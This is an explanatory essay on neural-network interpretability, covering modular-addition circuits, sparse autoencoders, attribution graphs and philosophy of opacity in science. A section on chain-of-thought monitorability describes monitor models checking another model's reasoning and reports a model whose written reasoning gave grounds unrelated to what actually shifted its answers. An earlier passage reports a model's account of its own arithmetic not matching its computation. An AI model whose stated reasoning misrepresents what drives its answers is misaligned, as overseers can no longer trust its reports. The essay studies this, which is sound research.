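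Nanda and colleagues found that training had arranged the numbers around circles. The method is easier to follow with modulus 5, where the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72 degrees apart around a circle, with 3 at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. Adding these two angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

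The network doesn't store angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them by formulas from school trigonometry:

cos 504° = cos 216° × cos 288° − sin 216° × sin 288° = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809

sin 504° = sin 216° × cos 288° + cos 216° × sin 288° = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (with rounding)

These are the coordinates of the point for 2. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(2π(a + b − c)/5), which is highest when c is the right answer. For a = 3 and b = 4, the scores are:

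| c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3 degrees apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles at once. The step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer off by one scores about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

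Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. A formula with just these five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million output scores. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but when they removed all the others, the network performed slightly better than before.

The account also helped explain how the network had learned. Early in training it got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Stein and Raidl cite it as poorly understood. Knowing the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They found that it grew gradually while the network was still failing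 on new sums. The jump in accuracy came later, as training removed the parts of the network that had memorised examples.

This network's features matched concepts that people already had, and finding the match took work but not a different kind of mind. At first, its opacity could have looked like the kind that Fazi and Humphreys describe, because nobody had programmed it to use circles and its activations didn't resemble sums. The network also has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's, which is largely unexplained. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand, although ARC also sets a stricter standard for an explanation.

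### Another way to do the same sum

Similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that some networks trained on addition modulo 59 used the method above, which they call the Clock, while others used one that nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. With modulus 5, the sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all equal 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

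The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. A standard transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, the part that moves information between positions in the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The two units in the second XOR network, for example, together compute the absolute value of x1 − x2. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant so that it couldn't do the multiplication, the network learned the Pizza.

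In a Pizza network, the strength of the answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. If they are on nearly opposite sides, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the answer is hard to determine. A Clock network doesn't have this weakness, so researchers can use it to recognise a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one circle in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs. The Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent, which shows that an explanation can fit most of the data and be wrong. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because the circles have their weak spots in different places.

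Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side, and some used procedures more complicated than either method.

*The Clock and the Pizza* shows that an explanation of one network may not hold for another with the same task. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that you can identify any whole number below 35 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. Similarly, each group of units in these networks narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in all the sets. If this is right, the networks differ in their details but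 follow the same procedure at a more abstract level, and researchers could apply an explanation at that level to other networks of this kind.

### Finding features in a language model

Addition modulo 113 has a neat mathematical solution, and the researchers knew the task before they started. A language model, by contrast, does a vast number of tasks, and many of its units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units.

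Suppose a network has two units but needs to represent three concepts: sport, music and law. After training, it could represent sport as the activations (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and law as (−0.5, −0.87). A researcher who looks at the first unit alone can't distinguish music from law. But she can compare both activations with each concept's pattern by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For a text about music, this gives −0.5 for sport, 1 for music and −0.5 for law. The ReLU function turns the negative numbers into zeros, which leaves only music. If all three concepts were active at once, their patterns would cancel out, leaving both units at zero, so the arrangement works only if that rarely happens.

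In a real model, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. It turns the model's activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(A·x + b)

x̂ = B·f

loss = (size of x − x̂)² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

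Here A, B and b are parameters that training adjusts, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to interpret, but makes x̂ a less accurate copy of x. To label a feature, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Many features have a recognisable theme, such as a place or a sentiment, that no single unit had.

### Tracing one answer at a time

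A list of features doesn't tell us how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing those links, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the model's multi-layer perceptrons do to activations rather than rebuilding the activations themselves. These layers process the information at each position in the text. The researchers can then replace the units in those layers with the transcoder's features to get a "replacement model" that is easier to read. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

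To study one answer, they draw an attribution graph:

1. They run the prompt through both models and correct every mismatch, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation.
2. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. If a feature has the value 2 and its connection to a later feature has the weight 0.3, it adds 0.6.
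3. They remove the parts that matter least. Typically this cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, while the graph loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour it explained.
4. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.
5. They change features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first identified the state as Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".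 The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the intermediate step.

More surprisingly, the model seems to plan some rhymes in advance when it writes verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss the features.

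The model's arithmetic is worth comparing with that of the network that adds on a circle. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and produced a feature for sums near 92. The other handled the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

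When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it had got the answer, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in school. But their graph for this longer prompt showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

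The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so that volume dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature's role in completing academic references would have been hard to guess in advance, and a test of arithmetic would probably have missed it.

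### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model does. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so they also had to choose what to leave out of the paper's simple diagrams.

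One difficulty is that the replacement model only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without corrections for a smaller test model with 18 layers, and compared the two models' most likely next word, or piece of a word. They matched about half the time. The test included only cases in which the original was right but not very confident, so the figure would probably be higher for easy predictions. When the researchers add corrections for a particular prompt, the outputs match perfectly, but the explanation can go no further wherever it reaches a correction.

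The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. In one of the study's own examples, a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the graph left out an important step because that step worked by changing the attention patterns. Better methods might fill this gap.

Researchers have also tested whether features help with practical work. One failure that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, poor detection of harmful intent, comes from *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The study's simple baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers tested both methods on messages like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

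The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar messages. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the examples it was trained on. A detector using about twenty features did well on messages similar to the training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, although it still found them helpful for some jobs, such as spotting flaws in a data set.

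One possible reason for the result is that a probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. But to build a probe, researchers must already know what to look for and supply labelled examples, so nobody would have built one for journal volumes that end in 6. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not how the model uses it. The results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to find things that nobody was looking for.

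Many leading researchers in the field agree that their methods have serious problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who include Nanda, Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, discuss a long list of them. For sparse autoencoders and related methods, the list includes the following:

- The rebuilt activations differ too much from the real ones.
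- Training an autoencoder for a large model is expensive.
- The methods assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which may not always be true.
- They don't explain how features are arranged relative to one another.
- They take apart a network's activations, not the mechanisms that produce them.

The network that learned addition shows why the arrangement matters. An autoencoder could assign a separate feature to each of the 113 numbers. Every feature would have a clear label, and together they could rebuild the network's representation of its inputs. But a list of these features would leave out the circles, and nobody could explain how the network adds without the circles.

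### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Researchers have since tried other ways of reading activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. They ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on two other Claude models.

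The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, either immediately or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so researchers average it over a thousand prompts. The result is a table for each layer that converts any set of activations into a ranked list of words. Researchers can also use the table in reverse to add a concept to the activations or remove it.

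In one test, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high on a list of words read from the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby. In another test, they told the model to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the output.

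At any point, only about 25 of these word patterns are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations that can be built from a few of these patterns. It accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer, but strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. They then adjusted the two parts to equal strength and used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside it.

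When the J-space is suppressed, a model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, does not involve the J-space. One experiment shows that a model can represent and use information that is not in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but the word "past" never appeared on the lists. When they instead asked when the events in the same passage took place, "past" appeared on the lists while the model was reading the passage.

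The lens therefore makes part of a model readable but leaves most of it out. Without extensions, it handles only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. The study compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience about how information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning, but its value for understanding models doesn't depend on that comparison. *J-Space*, an article on the machine-learning platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method without access to Claude.

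### When the written reasoning gets shorter

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so people can read it without a transcoder or a lens. The model also reads its earlier steps as it continues, so they can affect the answer, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards. But as the addition example shows, a plausible account of a calculation may not describe the calculation that took place.

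OpenAI measures how much its models' written reasoning reveals, which it calls monitorability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of other cases it correctly clears. If it is the product of these two rates, as its name (g-mean²) suggests, a monitor with rates of 80 and 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

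When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under ordinary conditions, most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty or nearly so. When the researchers compared long passages of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared, but not everywhere. On some health questions, a change the researchers had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol.

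People lost part of a convenient record with Astra, which also shows that opacity can increase from one model to the next because of how a company designs and trains its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried that this made Astra itself harder to monitor than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If companies can agree to keep written reasoning readable, this kind of opacity is at least partly a matter of choice.

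### How much of a large model can anyone explain?

No published study seems to have measured what share of a leading model's behaviour researchers can explain. In its 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Results since then give no reason to think this has changed.

The figures that researchers publish don't measure how much of a model they understand. The researchers who reported insight into a quarter of prompts were estimating how often they were satisfied, using prompts they chose themselves and a model that is now two years old. That doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. Shares of variation don't measure effects on behaviour either, since the J-space accounts for a small share of the variation but has a large effect on what the model reports.

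To measure how often they can explain a model's answers, researchers would need to take a random sample of the requests people send it, set a standard for a successful explanation in advance, and report every failure. The result would still depend on the standard. For example, the graph for "Austin" explains why the answer changes to "Sacramento" when somebody swaps the states, but it doesn't explain how the model learned where Dallas is or everything else it computed to produce one word.

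## Whether science needs to see inside its models

Researchers can still explain only a small part of what a large network does. Some philosophers argue that this matters less to science than people suppose, because scientists can learn about the world from a model, or have good reason to trust it, without knowing how it works inside.

### The link between a model and the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan starts *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* with a model simple enough to run on a checkerboard. The economist Thomas Schelling used it to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coins on the board and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where only 30 per cent of its neighbours are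 of its own kind.

Anybody can understand this model completely, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. To learn whether real neighbourhoods become segregated this way, researchers had to find out whether people move house for the reasons the model assumes, and they gathered limited evidence of this only many years later. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model.

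Sullivan points out that scientists already ignore much of what happens inside their models. To work out 7!, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, a program can multiply upwards from 1 or break the problem down from 7. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which. Sullivan accepts that this ignorance has a limit, since the checkerboard could hardly explain anything if people knew only that scattered coins went in and segregated coins came out. But she thinks people know more than this about deep networks, because they know how the networks were built and trained. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, to check roughly what a network responds to.

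Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. Link uncertainty is therefore low, and Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention.

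Another network, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It is surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict. This shows that past records contain enough information to predict the illness, but it doesn't show why people develop it. The network did poorly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of those tests doesn't distinguish the patients who will develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not just on the course of the disease.

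The remaining network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly distinguished them in 91 per cent of cases for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they noted that the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Much of the other evidence also counts against the theory, so Sullivan thinks we can learn nothing from this network about the origins of sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

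The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help understanding, so opacity isn't the only obstacle to it. Because opacity doesn't vary among them, though, the comparison doesn't rule it out as one of the obstacles. Sullivan's argument also relies on some knowledge of what the networks respond to. For example, critics can object to the hormone theory partly because the network's makers had noticed the role of grooming.

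A related worry is that all the understanding comes from the background evidence, since dermatologists understood moles before anyone trained a network on them. Sullivan replies that the network could discover new visual patterns, which would improve understanding once researchers had investigated them. This seems right, but researchers can't investigate a pattern until they know what it is, and to find that out they have to learn something about the network.

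### When a prediction explains something

Beisbart sets out what it would take for a network to help somebody understand why a particular thing happened. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, he considers a scientist who has trained a network to make good predictions and knows little else about it. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he proposes five conditions:

- the network contains an explanation, for example a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information;
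- the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects;
- the scientist accepts it;
- she can use it to draw conclusions, including about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances;
- she has good reasons for accepting it.

One of Beisbart's examples is a set of networks that predicted the weather only slightly less well than a leading conventional model, although their makers had used almost no meteorology to build them. He rewrites such a prediction as an argument with two premises. The first is that the weather now has certain measured values, and the second is that later values depend on them in the way the network calculates. The conclusion is that the weather will have certain values later. The second premise may be accurate, but nobody knows whether it contains a law or describes a cause. A conventional weather model uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which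 describe how fluids move and also explain many things other than weather.

The network may contain an explanation too, but the scientist can't tell whether it does, so she has no explanation to accept or reason with. She could learn to anticipate the network's predictions by running it many times, but Beisbart doubts that she would then understand *why* a storm occurred.

Beisbart also discusses a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of planets. The researchers had designed it around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. He describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still an achievement, since nobody had given the network the law of gravitation, but the researchers could recognise the explanation only because they already knew a good deal about it.

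Beisbart thinks his conclusions are compatible with more hopeful ones, because scientists can use a network to look for an explanation even if its predictions don't explain anything by themselves. For example, Knüsel and Baumberger studied a machine-learning model (not a deep network) that reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when it included human influence on the climate. If the model represents the climate accurately, this result is evidence that people have caused at least part of the warming, and scientists can see that without tracing the model's calculations.

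The disagreement with Sullivan is therefore partly about what "provide understanding" means. By Beisbart's standard, a doctor who sees the verdict "melanoma" doesn't learn from the network why the mole is dangerous, though she may know why from dermatology. This standard seems closer to what people usually mean by understanding why. It also makes some interpretability necessary, because the scientist has to know that the network uses quantities that matter in the explanation. That requires much less than a full account of every unit.

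### What interpretability is for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal at all. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, her paper "Against Interpretability" argues that the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into practice. Krishnan also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy, and that they should pursue those goals directly, using whatever methods work.

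A bank, for example, can test its model for fairness without looking at the model's weights. To find out whether the model treats women worse than men, the bank can submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. It can also compare approval rates among people who later repaid their loans. These tests may be more informative than a list of the model's features, because an innocent-looking feature such as occupation can stand in for sex. But they cover only the kinds of unfairness that somebody thought to test for.

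The same approach applies to trust. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trusting a model means only being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. But people may also care about which cases a model gets right, not only how many, or doubt that it was trained for the right goal. A model that forecasts crime could make accurate predictions and still lead the police to patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily. People can find that problem by studying how the police use the forecasts, which supports Krishnan's point.

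Her complaint about vagueness is less convincing, because a word can cover several things and still be useful. "Health" covers both blood pressure and eyesight, and doctors can measure each. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, treat clarifying the concept of interpretability and explaining its value as tasks for philosophers. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes to classify kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. Explaining one classification by the pixels of an image would then differ from explaining a weight by the training data.

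In *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy* (2024), Räz also examines why linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and decision trees are so interpretable. Räz finds that people gain interpretability in different ways, but that it is possible to say clearly what it amounts to in each case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that even these models are not very interpretable when a linear model has hundreds of features and complicated interactions, or when a decision tree is deep.

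A simple model can also be easy to read and misleading. Suppose a disease affects nobody under 65 and one in ten people aged 65 or over. A linear model can't represent this sudden jump using age alone. If the data also record who receives a pension, and everybody's pension starts at 65, the model can fit perfectly by giving pensions a weight of 0.1 and age a weight of zero. Many readers would wrongly conclude from these weights that pensions matter and age doesn't. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a similar effect in an experiment based on mortality data. The outcome depended only on age and body mass index, but as the relationship became less linear, the linear model began to use irrelevant features. A more complex model built from many decision trees showed more accurately which features mattered.

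These examples complicate a popular remedy for opacity. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, recommends building interpretable models from the start, at least for many purposes, instead of trying to explain black boxes after the fact. She argues that with extra work and expert knowledge, interpretable models can usually match the accuracy of opaque ones. Where that is true, her advice is sensible, but someone still has to check that the interpretable model describes the world correctly.

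### Finding a hypothesis and defending it

Scientists can get an idea from anywhere, including a dream, as long as they test it properly afterwards. Philosophers of science therefore distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they defend them. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity is a problem mainly in the context of justification. If scientists use a network only to find a promising hypothesis and then support it in some other way, they don't need to know how the network works.

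His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric properties of a knot were related to an algebraic one called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 25 per cent, so there was probably a relationship to find. By measuring how much each input affected the network's error, they found three quantities that mattered most. They combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then constructed examples that broke their first guess, and revised it into a theorem:

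|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of a knot K, vol(K) and inj(K) are two other geometric quantities, and c is a constant. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. The mathematicians proved it, and the proof doesn't use the network, so its validity doesn't depend on where they got the idea.

Duede's other case is the prediction of where aftershocks will occur after a large earthquake. One way to score a prediction method is by how often it rates a place that had an aftershock as more likely to have one than a place that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a deep network scored 0.85, so the theory was clearly missing something. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. One was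 the maximum change in shear stress, the force that pushes rock sideways. None of the three was an input or an output of the network. According to Duede, seismologists can justify the improved theory by its fit with physics and by its own predictions, whatever happens inside the network.

The mathematicians measured the importance of their network's inputs, which could count as looking inside it. Duede fairly replies that they already knew what the inputs meant and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. The larger limitation is that his argument applies only when scientists have another way to support the result. He accepts that opacity remains a problem when they treat a network's output as the finding itself, as in protein-structure prediction. A doctor who must act immediately on a network's diagnosis is in the same position.

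An automatic check can sometimes supply the justification that an opaque model's output lacks. Duede and Davey imagine an opaque model that writes a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read, and a separate, transparent program that checks each step as a mathematician would. They argue that the result still counts as mathematical knowledge.

### Instruments, experts and track records

People who have no independent proof may still have a track record to rely on. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Jongsma apply this view to computer systems, arguing that scientists may believe a system's results if it gives trustworthy answers most of the time, even if no one can follow its workings. Doboszewski and Elder take a similar view and point out that the idea is familiar from scientific instruments, citing the philosopher Ian Hacking's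 discussion of microscopes. A biologist can check a microscope by looking at a tiny grid of known size, without studying the theory of lenses.

Duede thinks a good record on test data raises confidence in a model but usually falls short of what scientific disciplines demand. A thermometer illustrates the difficulty. Suppose somebody fills a glass tube with water, marks the levels at temperatures between 10 and 80 degrees Celsius, and confirms many times that the readings are right. At zero, the thermometer will still read several degrees too high, because water expands again when it cools below about 4 degrees. The earlier tests didn't cover those conditions. Someone could have predicted the failure by knowing how water expands or by having tested the thermometer in the cold.

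Accuracy on test data can also hide failures in conditions the test covers. The melanoma network was trained mainly on white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones. Suppose a test set has 900 images of light skin, of which a network gets 95 per cent right, and 100 images of dark skin, of which it gets 60 per cent right. Its overall accuracy is still 91.5 per cent. In another of Sullivan's examples, a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. If the test photographs also show wolves in snow, the test won't expose the mistake, but a saliency map may.

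Doboszewski and Elder describe a more technical failure in cosmology. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes, and it could estimate the overall density of matter to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But when they trained it on galaxies from either of two families of simulations, it couldn't make the estimate for galaxies from the other. They discovered this by testing the network, without looking inside it. But because it was opaque, they couldn't easily tell what it had learned from one family that didn't apply to the other.

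People also trust human experts partly because of their track record. The March 2026 post on Crooked Timber points out that human minds are often opaque to each other. Duede and Davey discuss a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has nearly always been right, her colleagues have good grounds to believe her next claim, but Duede and Davey think her colleagues don't gain mathematical knowledge from it. Most experts are easier to judge, because their colleagues have had similar training, can question them, and know from long experience what mistakes people tend to make. But a network may fail on a case that any person would find easy.

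An average can be a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose a doctor correctly classifies 90 per cent of tumours as benign or malignant, a network correctly classifies 95 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 14 per cent of cases, and the doctor will be right in about a third of those. She can tell from these averages that she should usually defer to the network, but not in which cases she shouldn't. If she could see that the network was responding to a ruler in the photograph, she would know to ignore its answer. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes such joint decisions worse or keeps a model from working well in new settings. On this account, doctors need as much transparency as it takes to avoid those problems.

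How much scientists need to know about a model also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, applies the argument about regulators and dangerous chemicals to machine learning. When a false conclusion could do more harm, scientists need stronger evidence connecting the model to the world and more transparency about the model's inferences. This qualifies her earlier argument, since opacity that hardly matters for sorting galaxies may be unacceptable in deciding who needs surgery.

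### Pictures of black holes

Black hole imaging is a good test of these ideas because nobody can visit a black hole to check the result. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) combines radio telescopes around the world. In 2019 its scientists published the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87, and in 2022 one of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

The telescopes collect only a small part of the information needed for an image, so many different images fit the same data. For example, if we know only that the brightnesses of two neighbouring points add up to 10, they could be 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. Assuming that neighbouring points are similarly bright would favour 5 and 5, but the assumption could be wrong. The EHT scientists therefore used several methods, which fill in the missing information in different ways, and trusted the features that most of the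 results shared. They accepted the ring but treated the positions of the bright spots on it as products of the imaging, because those positions changed from method to method.

None of the EHT's official images used machine learning. Scientists are considering it because their data arrive faster than they can analyse them. An image of M87's black hole from observations made in 2018, for instance, came out only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

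- its training examples cover a wide range of physical possibilities;
- researchers keep track of the biases it may introduce;
- they have tested it in conditions that other methods have already explored;
- its results agree with those of independent methods.

They consider the first two necessary in every case. The third makes a method trustworthy in familiar conditions, and the fourth can support its use in new ones.

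Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in archival images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers trained a network on their classifications. The network found 2,487 more candidates, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder see no need to open this black box, and for finding asteroids they seem to be right. But scientists still had to check the candidates, since nearly a third weren't confirmed. Checking them also couldn't reveal any trails the network had missed, so the scientists would need a further test before using the network to estimate how many asteroids there are.

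PRIMO is the most prominent machine-learning method applied to black holes. In 2023, researchers affiliated with the Event Horizon Telescope used it to make an image of M87's black hole that was about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learns patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them to fill gaps in the telescope data. It isn't a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder don't consider its algorithm especially opaque. They worry instead about the simulations, which calculate the motion of hot gas in very strong gravity.

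Nobody can yet explain why these simulations fail to match Sagittarius A*. The EHT scientists compared them with eleven observed properties of the black hole, and none of the standard versions matched all eleven. Six experimental versions seemed to match at first, but each failed at least one test when the scientists ran it for longer. The cause could be missing physics, a faulty measurement or a numerical error. Scientists wrote these programs and know what the variables stand for, yet they can't tell which assumption to change.

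The simulations do better for M87's black hole, where a clear class of them matches the observations. PRIMO has also passed several tests there. It reconstructed simulated images with various shapes, including some of black holes that spin at a different rate from those in its training data. A related method, trained on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, could also reconstruct the images, although it needed more patterns. These tests are good evidence for the features that the telescopes can resolve.

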